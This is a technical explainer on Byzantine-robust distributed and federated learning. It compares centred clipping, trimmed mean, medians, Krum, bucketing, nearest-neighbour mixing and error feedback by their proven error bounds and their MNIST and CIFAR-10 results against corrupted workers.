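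## How many corrupted workers can centred clipping tolerate?

When all honest workers draw on the same data, the original 2021 theorem covers centred clipping if up to 10% of workers are corrupted. A 2026 version that adjusts its clipping radius at every step has a guarantee for any share below one third. Another 2026 proof reaches one half, the limit for any rule, but it requires a radius that no server can compute. Centred clipping may tolerate more corruption in practice than these proofs cover.

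### The limit for every rule

No rule can bound the error once half of the workers are corrupted. Below one half, every rule has an error of at least order δρ² for some distributions of honest messages, where ρ² is the mean squared distance between two honest messages.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove the second limit with two situations that look the same to the server. With 25 workers, up to two of them corrupted, and ρ = 1, the situations are:

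- **Everyone is honest.** Each worker sends 3.54 with probability 4% and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.14.
- **Two workers are corrupted.** Every honest worker sends 0, so the true mean is 0, and the corrupted workers forge the values of 3.54.

In the first situation, at most two workers send the large value about 92% of the time, so two corrupted workers can usually imitate that situation. In general, the large value is ρ/√δ and has probability δ/2. The two means are then ρ√δ/2 apart, and the squared gap is δρ²/4. A rule that outputs their midpoint has a squared error of δρ²/16 in both situations. The theorem as printed gives δρ², which has the right order but omits the smaller constant that the proof supports.

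### The 2021 theorem

For δ of at most 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that l clipping steps from any starting centre v_0 give

E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ (9.7δ)^l · 3 · E‖v_0 − x̄‖² + 4000δρ²,

where x̄ is the honest average. The first term is what remains of the initial error. Each step multiplies it by 9.7δ, which is 0.097 when 1% of workers are corrupted and 0.97 when 10% are. At 10%, halving the first term takes 23 steps.

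The second term doesn't shrink with more steps. At δ = 0.1 it is 400ρ², which allows the result to be 20ρ away from the honest average. Picking one honest worker's message at random gives an expected squared error of about ρ²/2, and the theorem guarantees a smaller error than that only if fewer than one worker in 8,000 is corrupted. Its constants are therefore no guide to the accuracy to expect. The theorem is useful because it shows that the error stays finite whatever the corrupted workers send, and that the second term is proportional to δ.

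The proof builds on an easy case. If every honest message were certain to lie within ρ of the centre, a radius of ρ would leave all of them intact, and the squared error would be of order δ²ρ². But the theorem only assumes a bound on the mean squared distance, so a few honest messages may lie far away and lose some of their length. The argument then has three parts:

1. **One step from a good centre.** Let B² be a bound on the centre's mean squared distance from the true mean. The new error comes from the length that clipping removes from honest messages, from ordinary sampling noise and from the corrupted workers' pull. A radius that balances the first and last of these, as in the simplified calculation earlier, gives a squared error of at most 8δB² + 22δρ². If B = ρ, that is 30δρ².
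2. **Several steps from a poor centre.** After the first step, the centre depends on the same honest messages that the next step uses. The proof can no longer assume that their noise averages out, so it allows a full ρ² for noise instead of about ρ²/n. Repeated steps then reduce the squared error only to a multiple of ρ², which is 154ρ² in the worst case.
3. **A last step with fresh messages.** The proof randomly holds back a third of the workers, runs the repeated steps on the other two thirds, and takes one final step with the third it held back. Up to a share 3δ of that group may be corrupted. The final bound is 24δ · 154ρ² + 66δρ², or 3,762δρ², which the theorem rounds up to 4000δρ².

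Most of the constant comes from the worst case in the second part. At δ = 0.01, the same argument gives about 200δρ².

Nobody who uses centred clipping splits the workers this way, so with several clipping steps the theorem covers a different procedure from the usual one. Taking a single step from the previous aggregate avoids the split, but the proof then requires the centre to be independent of the honest messages. The centre is independent when workers send fresh gradients, but not exactly so when they use momentum, because each message then contains old gradients that also influenced the centre.

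The published proof is itself a correction. Karimireddy and colleagues thank Eduard Gorbunov for pointing out a mistake in their earlier one.

In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues objected that the theorem holds only for corrupted shares below 1/9.7, the point at which further steps stop reducing the initial error. They called this limit "clearly sub-optimal", and their own analysis covers the trimmed mean, both medians and a variant of Krum at any share below one half. They also objected that centred clipping is impractical because it requires the variance of the gradients to be known in advance. For these reasons, they left it out of their list of rules with proven resilience.

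Karimireddy and colleagues said they had not tried to optimise the constants, and they left raising the limit towards one half to future work. In 2023, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues) still restricted centred clipping to δ ≤ 0.1 in a comparison of seven rules.

In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments, 20% or 44% of the workers were corrupted, both far above the theorem's 10% limit. The results are evidence that centred clipping can work beyond that limit, but the theorem does not explain why.

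### One half, with an ideal radius

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* settles whether the 10% limit belongs to the rule or to the proof. The full title is *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), and it proves that centred clipping has a breakdown point of one half if the radius satisfies

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (‖v − x̄‖² + s²),

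where s² is the variance of the honest messages. The squared error is then at most ν·s² with

ν = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))).

With 25 workers, ν is 0.70 for two corrupted workers, 4.0 for five and about 244 for 11. It becomes infinite only when half the workers are corrupted, so the 10% limit came from the 2021 proof. But to set this clipping radius, the server would need the distance between the centre and the honest mean, and if it had the honest mean, it would not need a robust rule.

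Clipping with a fixed radius has no such guarantee, even with a single corrupted worker. In the earlier example with identical honest messages, an error remains even though the honest variance is zero. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) notes that no finite ν can cover that error.

With a fixed radius, the error is still finite if fewer than half of the workers are corrupted. Once the centre is far from the honest messages, each honest message pulls it back with the full length τ, and together they outweigh the corrupted messages.

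### Setting the radius from the distances

Gaucher and colleagues compute a new radius in every step from the messages themselves. The server needs an upper limit f on the number of corrupted workers but does not need to know the noise. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the distance d_i of every message from the centre v.
2. Set τ to the 2f-th largest of these distances.
3. Clip the deviations to length τ, add them up, divide by n − f instead of n, and add the result to v.

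In the earlier five-worker example, the messages are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and the centre starts at 0.8. With f = 1, the radius τ is the second-largest distance from the centre, 0.3. The clipped deviations add up to 1.1, and dividing by four moves the centre to 1.075. The next step has a radius of 0.175 and moves the centre to about 1.044. With further steps the centre converges to 1.033, compared with 1.125 for a fixed radius of 0.5. If all four honest workers send 1.0, the radius shrinks towards zero with the distances, and the centre converges to exactly 1.0.

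The proof is short. Before the step, v − x̄ is the average of v − x_i over the n − f honest workers. Because the server divides by n − f, the step would land exactly on x̄ if it left every honest message intact and the corrupted workers contributed nothing. There are only two ways to miss, so the new error is at most

(1/(n − f)) · [Σ max(d_i − τ, 0) + fτ],

where the sum runs over the honest workers. The sum is the length that clipping removes from honest messages, and fτ is the most that f corrupted workers can add.

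By the choice of τ, 2f messages are at distance τ or more. At most f of them are corrupted, so at least f are honest. Each of these honest messages contributes d_i − τ to the sum, and their −τ terms cancel the fτ term. The remainder is at most the sum of d_i over these honest messages.

There are at most 2f of these. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of k numbers is at most k times the sum of their squares. The new squared error is therefore at most

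(2f/(n − f)) · (‖v − x̄‖² + s²),

because the mean of d_i² over the honest workers is the centre's squared distance from x̄ plus the honest variance. Call the factor in front r. If r is below 1, repeated steps bring the squared error down to at most r/(1 − r) · s², which gives

ν = 2f/(n − 3f).

The condition r < 1 is equivalent to f < n/3. The proof gives no guarantee when f ≥ n/3, but it does not show that the rule fails there.

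This argument uses no probability and doesn't require independent messages or a reserved group of workers, so it also applies when workers send momentum. Under the 2021 definition of robustness, which allows an error of cδρ², the argument gives c = 1/(1 − 3δ). For two corrupted workers out of 25, c is about 1.3, compared with 4,000 in the 2021 theorem. The initial error also shrinks faster, because each step multiplies it by 0.17 instead of 0.78.

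The next table compares the proven values of ν for 25 workers. Lower values are better:

| Rule | f = 2 | f = 5 | f = 8 | f = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, adaptive radius | 0.21 | 1.0 | 16 | No guarantee |
| Trimmed mean | 0.63 | 2.7 | 10 | 103 |
| Geometric and coordinate-wise medians | 4.8 | 7.1 | 14 | 87 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 8.0 | 11 | 28 |
| Lower bound for every rule, f/(n − 2f) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 3.7 |

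The adaptive radius has the best guarantee until about 31% of workers are corrupted, after which the other rules overtake it as it nears its limit of one third. With two corrupted workers, its guarantee is within about a factor of two of the lower bound. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier, much worse coefficient for centred clipping, which grows with the square root of the number of honest workers and comes to 9.8 in this case.

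The table's figures for the trimmed mean and Krum use the formulas from the original analysis by Allouah and colleagues, as quoted in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025). They differ from the figures in Gaucher and colleagues' paper, which prints both formulas with an extra factor of six.

The correction changes one of Gaucher and colleagues' comparisons. They treat ν < 1 as the condition for a useful training guarantee. They report that the adaptive rule needs more than 5f workers to meet it, while the trimmed mean needs about 25f. With the original formula, the trimmed mean needs only about 9f, so the adaptive rule's advantage is much smaller. Tighter proofs for the other rules could change the ranking.

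The adaptive radius also requires the server to rank the workers' distances in every step, which is difficult under secure aggregation because the server sees only a sum.

### Misjudging the number of corrupted workers

Under the adaptive rule, the server must guess the number of corrupted workers instead of the noise. Chen and colleagues analyse what happens when the number it allows for, f̂, differs from the true number, f.

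Underestimating f, the number of corrupted workers, can make training diverge. For any estimate f̂ below f, there is a rule that is robust to f̂ corrupted workers but has no bound on its error with f of them. The trimmed mean is one example. If it drops the three largest values of a parameter and four corrupted workers send enormous ones, one enormous value remains in the average.

Adaptive clipping has the same weakness. Suppose the server allows for two corrupted workers but there are four. The fourth-largest distance sets the radius, so the corrupted workers can control it by sending four distant messages. If they all send the same distant vector, the server eventually clips nothing and the result converges to the plain average. A fixed radius is safer in this respect because it limits each worker's influence, however many are corrupted.

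Overestimating f has a smaller cost. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule designed for f̂ corrupted workers cannot have a coefficient below

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

when only f are corrupted. The argument is the same as in the earlier example with messages at 0 and 1, but with f̂ messages at 1 and only f corrupted workers.

With 25 workers, two of them corrupted, this lower bound is 0.10 if the server allows for two corrupted workers and 0.53 if it allows for eight. If the server allows for eight and none are corrupted, the bound is still 0.47. Chen and colleagues also show that a modified version of Krum, which first averages each message with its neighbours, comes within a factor of 84 of the bound.

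They tested the trade-off with the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, using 16 workers. In the runs where the workers' data were most alike, the final accuracies included:

| Number allowed for | No corrupted workers | Four corrupted workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 74.0% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. When honest workers have similar data, the results favour overestimating the number of corrupted workers. Underestimating the number by one lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than two. A subtler attack might make the difference smaller, because these corrupted workers only sent random vectors, which are easy to filter out if the server drops enough of them.

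### How much corruption slows training

With identical data, corruption below the tolerated share need not leave a permanent error, but it does slow training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with worker momentum and any rule that meets their definition, the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√(σ²(1/n + cδ)/T).

With no corrupted workers, this is the best possible rate for ordinary SGD, and the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy falls in proportion to the number of workers. The δ term removes much of the benefit of adding workers. If c = 1 and 8% of workers are corrupted, going from 25 workers to 2,500 reduces 1/n + δ from 0.12 to 0.08, so training needs only a third fewer rounds. Without corrupted workers, it would need a hundredth as many.

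Adding workers makes the honest average more precise, but it does not remove the δ term, because individual messages stay just as noisy. A corrupted worker can still hide a shift as large as the spread of single messages, and the share of corrupted workers is unchanged. Larger batches or momentum help because they reduce that spread. If the number of corrupted workers stays fixed instead of their share, δ falls like 1/n and the speedup from adding workers returns.

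Compared with training without attackers, the main term in the required number of rounds grows by a factor of about 1 + cf. For two corrupted workers and c = 4,000, the factor is 8,001. With the adaptive radius, c is about 1.3 and the factor is about 3.6, which makes the guarantee far more useful. The learning rate recommended by the theory falls, and the recommended β moves closer to 1, as the corrupted share rises.

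Newer analyses show the same pattern. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which the server robustly combines the workers' momenta and then rescales the result to a fixed length. This limits the size of each step on losses whose curvature grows with the gradient. The gradient's length falls as 1/K^(1/4) over K rounds, which corresponds to 1/√K for its square. Only one of the two noise terms in the bound shrinks as honest workers join. The permanent error in the bound disappears when the honest workers have identical data.

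Momentum also helps when data arrive as a stream. Dong and colleagues measure regret, the total loss beyond that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the honest workers' losses are independent draws from one distribution, robust aggregation with momentum and a constant step size keeps regret over T rounds to order √T, so the average excess loss per round tends to zero. If an adversary can choose the losses, regret can grow in proportion to T.

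Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a faster rate for a variance-reduced form of momentum. Each worker computes the gradient of its new batch at both the current and the previous model, and uses the difference to bring its old momentum up to date. The squared gradient length then falls like

(σ√(1/n + cδ)/T)^(2/3).

Reducing it a hundredfold takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times for ordinary momentum. The dependence on δ remains, and each worker computes two gradients per round. Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments used ordinary momentum, so they do not test this version.

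Shi and colleagues asked how few gradient computations any method of a broad class could need. For non-convex losses and identical data, reaching a gradient of length ε requires each honest worker to compute at least on the order of

LΔ · (νσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((1 − δ)nε⁴) + 1/ε²)

gradients, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change and Δ is the initial excess loss. The first term is the cost of robust aggregation, the second is the cost of ordinary noise, and the third would remain even with exact gradients.

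A simpler case with a strongly convex loss shows where the first term comes from. Suppose the true gradient has length 2ε and each worker averages m noisy gradients before sending a message. The variance of the messages is then about σ²/m, and a rule with coefficient ν may have a squared error of νσ²/m. As long as this exceeds 4ε², the rule may return zero without violating its guarantee, in which case the model never moves. So m must be at least νσ²/(4ε²). The number of workers does not appear in this bound because adding workers does not reduce the variance of each message.

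Shi and colleagues designed methods that combine larger batches with Nesterov's acceleration, which speeds up gradient descent. For non-convex losses, these methods match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but ordinary worker momentum already has the same leading terms, so there is little room for improvement. For strongly convex losses, the match is looser than Shi and colleagues suggest, because their upper bound has an extra factor of κ^(3/2) in the noise terms (1,000 when κ = 100), where κ is the ratio of the loss's largest to smallest curvature.

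The variance-reduced method can beat the ε⁴ terms because the lower bound covers only methods that add gradients with non-negative weights. The lower bound also assumes the worst rule with a given ν. An earlier bound by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li applies even to the best rule, but assumes bounded gradients. Its corruption term is proportional to δ² instead of ν. At a corrupted share of 8%, δ² is 0.0064, while ν is at least about 0.095. When gradients are bounded, a well-chosen rule might therefore need far fewer of them than an analysis based only on ν suggests.

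## What changes when honest workers hold different data?

When honest workers hold different data, corrupted workers can cause an error that neither momentum nor longer training removes. Every method can also fail with well under half of the workers corrupted. Several remedies that process the workers' messages before aggregation greatly improve accuracy in experiments, but in general they cannot overcome these limits.

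### Why momentum no longer suffices

Momentum averages out most of the batch noise but leaves the differences between workers' true gradients.

Suppose most honest workers have a true gradient of 1, one honest worker with unusual data has a true gradient of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Without momentum, the unusual worker is only one standard deviation from the others and is hard to distinguish from them. Momentum with β = 0.99 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.14, which puts the same worker 14 standard deviations away. The worker then stands out as clearly as one sending a hostile shift of the same size, so a rule that limits distant messages also limits the messages from this honest worker.

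Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separated the effects of noise and heterogeneity by training a small network on MNIST with 17 honest workers. They tested a version of Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians. When the workers had similar data but each batch was a single image, these rules did much worse than plain averaging without momentum, and adding momentum closed the gap. When the workers had very different data and the batches held 64 images, momentum had almost no effect, and the rules still did clearly worse than plain averaging.

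### The mimic attack

In an earlier example, honest workers sent +1 or −1 at random, and the median's errors cancelled over many rounds. If instead 13 of 25 workers hold data that always give +1 and the other 12 hold data that always give −1, the mean is 0.04 but the median is +1 in every round, so its errors add up.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) produced this failure on MNIST without any corrupted workers. They made the most common digit about 500 times as frequent as the rarest, sorted the images by label and divided them among 24 workers. The coordinate-wise median reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the plain average. Larger batches helped in the earlier test with imbalanced classes, but they do not help here because a worker that holds only one digit sends that digit's gradient whatever the batch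 size.

The mimic attack creates such an imbalance on purpose by having every corrupted worker copy the messages of one honest worker. No filter can reject the copies without also rejecting the original, because the messages are genuine. To choose a target, the attackers observe the honest messages for roughly the first pass over the data, estimate the direction in which they vary most, and copy the worker whose messages lie furthest along it.

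For example, if nine honest workers send +1, 11 send −1, and five corrupted workers copy one of the nine, the median moves from −1 to +1, while the mean moves only from −0.1 to 0.12. This attack therefore harms medians and Krum more than the plain average. With five corrupted workers out of 25 and MNIST sorted by label, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the average reached 92.7%.

With a radius of 10, centred clipping reached 91.5% accuracy under the mimic attack and 98.8% without corrupted workers. Both results were so close to the plain average's that the method probably clipped little. This supports using a large radius against mimicry, but a large radius also helps an attacker who sends long vectors.

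### The error that remains

A small example shows why no method can remove the error completely. Suppose 20 workers send gradients of the loss θ²/2 in every round, and five send gradients of (θ − 4)²/2. There are two possible explanations:

- **The five are corrupted.** The honest loss has its minimum at θ = 0.
- **Five of the 20 are corrupted.** The honest group consists of the other 15 and the five with unusual data, so the minimum is at θ = 1.

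The server receives the same messages from the same workers in both cases, so the final θ is at least 0.5 from the minimum in one of them. In that case, the squared gradient at θ is at least 0.25. The heterogeneity ζ² is 3 in the second case, so the error is at least ζ²/12.

The corrupted workers here follow the protocol exactly but use invented data, so their history looks like that of an honest worker with unusual data. Tracking what each worker sent therefore does not help against them, although it does help against forged noise.

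For general n and f, the same argument gives a squared gradient of at least f/(4(n − 2f)) · ζ², which is of order δζ² when the corrupted share is small. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound of that order and an upper bound that matches it up to a constant. The upper bound applies to worker momentum combined with any rule that meets the first definition of robustness and adapts automatically to the spread of the honest messages. It assumes smooth losses, independent noise of bounded variance, and a limit ζ² on the spread of the honest gradients at every θ.

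### A breakdown point below one half

That last assumption often fails. Suppose two honest workers fit a straight line by least squares, and their losses have gradients θ and 0. The variance between these gradients is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed ζ² once θ is large enough.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore used a weaker condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Write ∇L for the average of the honest workers' true gradients. The condition is that, for every θ,

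average of ‖∇L_i − ∇L‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖∇L‖².

This condition lets the honest workers' gradients differ more when their average is longer. G² limits the differences where the average gradient is zero, and B² limits how fast they can grow as it gets longer. The least-squares example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B² = 1. With B = 0, the condition reduces to the fixed limit, with G² in place of ζ².

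Under this condition, no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With B = 0 this is the familiar one half. With B² = 2 it is a quarter.

A four-worker example, simplified from their proof, shows why. Worker 1 has the loss (θ − z)²/2, worker 4 has θ²/2, and workers 2 and 3 have flat losses. Either worker 1 or worker 4 is corrupted. In both cases the honest gradients are g, 0 and 0, with mean g/3 and variance 2g²/9, so B² = 2 and G = 0. The server cannot tell whether the minimum is at 0 or at z, and z can be arbitrarily large, because only one of the three honest workers has any information about θ and the corrupted worker contradicts it.

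Below the breakdown point, the squared gradient that no method can avoid is

(1/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

With 25 workers and B² = 2, this is 0.03G² for two corrupted workers, 0.25G² for five and 1.5G² for six, and no bound is possible for seven.

B² can be large even for simple problems. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the steepest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ describes how sharply the average loss rises from its minimum. If L_max is ten times μ, B² is 19 and the guarantee applies only when fewer than 5% of workers are corrupted. A smaller B² may also satisfy the condition, in which case the true limit is higher.

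### Which bounds match

For gradient descent on full gradients, Allouah and colleagues proved that a rule with robustness coefficient ν brings the average squared gradient down to νG²/(1 − νB²) if νB² is below 1. The condition is needed because, when G = 0, the spread of the honest gradients can be B times the length of their average, and the rule may miss that average by √ν times the spread. If νB² reaches 1, this error can be as long as the average itself, and the rule may return zero.

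A rule with the best possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), would reach the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²) exactly, but Allouah and colleagues knew of no such rule. Existing rules match the lower bound on the error up to a constant but tolerate a smaller share of corrupted workers. Centred clipping with the adaptive radius has the coefficient ν = 2f/(n − 3f), so its guarantee holds only for f/n < 1/(3 + 2B²). When B² = 2, this limit is 1/7 instead of 1/4, so the guarantee covers three corrupted workers out of 25 instead of six.

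Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis to random batches. Without momentum, the remaining error is of order ν(σ² + G²)/(1 − νB²), and with momentum it is of order νG²/(1 − νB²). They also proved matching lower bounds by constructing, for any ν, a rule with that coefficient that leaves an error of this order. An analysis that uses only ν therefore can't give a better guarantee, although a particular rule may have a smaller error than the guarantee allows.

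The experimental evidence for a lower breakdown point comes from an MNIST test by Allouah and colleagues. Ten honest workers each held images of only one digit, and one to nine corrupted workers reversed the sign of their gradients. All four robust rules consistently failed once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupted. This agrees with the formula for B² = 2, but the rules' own breakdown points are below the theoretical limit, so the rules could have caused the failure instead of the data.

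### Bucketing

Bucketing makes the messages more alike before the server aggregates them. The server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and passes the averages to a robust rule. If 13 of 24 honest workers send +1 and 11 send −1, then with s = 2 about half of the random pairs contain one of each and average to zero, so the median of the pair averages is usually zero.

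Averaging messages in groups of s divides the mean squared distance between honest messages by s, but one corrupted worker contaminates its whole group, so the corrupted share can grow by a factor of s. With five corrupted workers out of 25, pairing gives 13 groups, of which up to five are contaminated. Groups of three give nine, of which up to five are contaminated, so contaminated groups can be the majority.

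Karimireddy and colleagues proved that bucketing reduces the squared error of Krum and the geometric median to order δρ², which is the best possible. The proof requires the corrupted share δ to be below a quarter for Krum and below one half for the geometric median. The server must also know δ to choose the bucket size s. The bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters.

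They repeated the two MNIST tests with pairs:

| Rule | Imbalanced, no attack | With pairs | Mimic attack | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

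Centred clipping gains little from bucketing, and the simplified calculation used to choose its radius suggests why. With the best radius, the squared error is about 2δD², where D² is the mean squared distance of honest messages from the centre. If the centre is at the honest mean, buckets of size s divide D² by s but multiply δ by up to s, so the bound stays the same.

In a wider comparison with five attacks, bucketing helped almost every rule, and centred clipping came close to attack-free accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues "strongly recommend" it for federated learning on this evidence. But centred clipping failed against label-flipping when β was 0.99 and the radius was scaled up to match the longer momentum vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues also had trouble with label-flipping at β = 0.99, so very high momentum seems risky for centred clipping when mislabelled data are a concern.

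### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour mixing in *Fixing by Mixing*, which is also the source of the second definition of robustness. The server replaces each message with the average of its n − f nearest messages, including the message itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. In the running example, with messages 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, mixing with f = 1 turns each of the four honest messages into 1.0 and the corrupted one into about 25.8.

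Centred clipping with a fixed radius of 0.5 still settles at 1.125 after mixing, because the corrupted message remains far outside the radius. With the adaptive radius, mixing improves the result from 1.033 to exactly 1.0.

Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing because its guarantee holds only on average over the random shuffles, and an unlucky shuffle can be much worse. Mixing involves no randomness. If a rule has coefficient ν, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

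(8f/(n − f)) · (ν + 1).

With 100 workers, two of them corrupted, mixing lowers the geometric median's proven coefficient from 4.2 to 0.84. It does not improve centred clipping's. With the adaptive radius, the formula gives four times the original value, and with a fixed radius the formula cannot be applied because there is no finite ν. Mixing also requires the distance between every pair of messages, so it takes about as much computation as Krum and loses centred clipping's compatibility with secure aggregation.

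The main experiment used MNIST with a very uneven split among 17 workers, four of them corrupted. For each run, Allouah and colleagues recorded the highest test accuracy at any point, and then took the lowest of these across five attacks:

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
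| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Attack-free training reached 98.0%. Mixing sometimes lowered accuracy. Against "a little is enough", for instance, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone but 81.3% after mixing. All four rules reached at least 96% against the mimic attack after mixing. Mimic was already the mildest of the five attacks without mixing for every rule except the coordinate-wise median. Mixing greatly improved the trimmed mean's accuracy even though it does not improve the order of that rule's coefficient, so these worst-case bounds predict little about accuracy.

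### Adaptive robust clipping

Part of that accuracy may have come from clipping, which the theory left out. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mixing experiments and several others also clipped the workers' vectors to a fixed length before aggregation, without a formal explanation of why this helped.

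Clipping gradients about zero to a fixed length has the same defect as using a fixed radius in centred clipping. If every honest worker sends the same gradient of length 10, a robust rule must return that gradient, but clipping to length 2 prevents this. In one MNIST test with three corrupted workers and ten honest ones, clipping to length 2 stopped a sign-flipping attack but failed completely against label-flipping.

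Adaptive robust clipping instead sets the clipping threshold from the lengths of the messages. The server clips the k longest messages to the length of the next longest, where k is 2f(n − f)/n rounded down. With 25 workers and f = 5, it clips the eight longest to the length of the ninth. A robust rule then combines the results. Clipping first raises the rule's coefficient from ν to at most 3ν.

The adaptive radius for centred clipping uses almost the same ranking, but it ranks distances from a centre instead of lengths. Adaptive robust clipping needs no centre, but an attacker can send a vector of ordinary length that points the wrong way, so the server still needs a robust aggregation rule after clipping. Allouah and colleagues tested it with Krum-type, median and trimmed-mean rules, always after mixing, but not with centred clipping.

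On MNIST with the most uneven split, one corrupted worker among 11 reduced the worst-case accuracy of the trimmed mean and the geometric median to about 15%. Adaptive clipping raised it above 85%. On CIFAR-10, with one corrupted worker among 17 and a very uneven split, adaptive clipping raised accuracy from 16.0% to 60.0% for the geometric median and from 40.7% to 60.5% for the trimmed mean. Accuracy without an attack was 70%. Clipping made little difference when the workers' data were more alike and few workers were corrupted.

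Allouah and colleagues attribute the benefit to good starting models. After adaptive clipping, the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest gradient, so attackers cannot move the model far off course in one step. If the honest gradients are also small at the start, the worst cases behind the lower bound cannot arise. As they scaled up the starting parameters, the benefit shrank, and it vanished at a factor of five. At that factor, training without attackers performed similarly badly.

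But the theorem behind this explanation guarantees an error below the usual lower bound only when the corrupted share is extremely close to 1/(2 + B²). With B² = 2, its constants require at least 2,880 workers to guarantee an error of at most half that bound. The experiments used fewer than 20, so they are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### When the data allow a better guarantee

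The lower bound on the error vanishes when G = 0, which happens if one model minimises every honest worker's loss at once. A large enough neural network may come close to this. As training approaches such a model, the honest gradients all shrink to zero, so attacks stand out more.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach a point with zero gradient in this case if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in the first definition of robustness. With c = 1, this limit is about 1.7 when 1% of workers are corrupted and 0.17 when 10% are. They measured B² for MNIST networks of different sizes and found that it fell as the networks grew.

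This result requires a rule whose error shrinks as the spread of the honest messages shrinks. Centred clipping with a fixed radius lacks this property. Karimireddy and colleagues left open how to set the radius automatically, and the adaptive radius of 2026 is one answer.

A different assumption improves the dependence on δ. In *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024) assume that every honest gradient lies within ζ_max of the honest average, instead of limiting only the mean squared distance to ζ². Their method, Momentum Screening, averages only those workers' momenta that have at least half of all the momenta within a set radius. With a suitable radius, every honest momentum passes, and a corrupted one can pass only if it lies fairly close to the honest ones. The remaining error is of order δ²ζ_max², and Murata and colleagues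 proved that no method can do better under this assumption.

Centred clipping has a guarantee of order δζ². Its radius depends on δ, and clipping to that radius may shorten honest messages. Momentum Screening does not need to know δ, but its radius depends on ζ_max and the noise. Ignoring constants, Momentum Screening has the better guarantee when δ is below (ζ/ζ_max)². Murata and colleagues measured ratios ζ_max/ζ of roughly 1 to 3 on image data and a realistic federated dataset. At a ratio of 3, the threshold for δ is 11%. If 19 of 20 honest workers have identical data and one is an outlier, the threshold falls to about 5%.

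## What do methods that combine error feedback with robust aggregation achieve?

These methods let honest workers send compressed or deliberately noisy messages while the server limits what a corrupted minority can do. The robust aggregation rule, not error feedback, provides this protection. Error feedback reduces the amount of data workers send, corrects the bias from clipping for privacy, and allows proofs with weaker assumptions.

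### Discarding the longest messages

*Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019) uses the original 2014 form of error feedback, in which each worker stores what it has not yet sent. The server discards a fixed share of the messages, those with the largest norms, and averages the rest. The discarded share must be at least δ, the share of workers that are corrupted.

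The server discards very long vectors, but a corrupted worker's vector stays in the average if its length is ordinary. The convergence proof therefore covers only a small share of corrupted workers. Even if the server discards exactly the right share of vectors, the proof allows at most 19% corrupted workers without compression, and this limit falls towards 10% as compression gets heavier.

The backlog also causes problems for aggregation rules that compare messages. In the earlier example, a worker with a constant gradient of (3, 2) can send only the larger entry of its total, so after the first few rounds it alternates between (0, 4) and (6, 0). Two honest workers with identical gradients can get out of step, so that one sends (0, 4) while the other sends (6, 0). If the server discards (6, 0) for being the longest message, that part of the gradient is permanently lost, because the worker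 has already removed it from its backlog.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that error feedback lowers the final error, but their bounds support this only in part. Let N be the number of examples per worker, d the number of parameters, M a limit on the length of honest gradients, and q the compressor's quality, where 1 means no compression. Compression adds an error of order (1 − q)d²/N without error feedback and δ²M²(1 − q)/q with it. Error feedback is an improvement when no worker is corrupted (δ = 0), because the second term vanishes. When some workers are corrupted, the second term does not shrink as workers get more data, whereas the first does.

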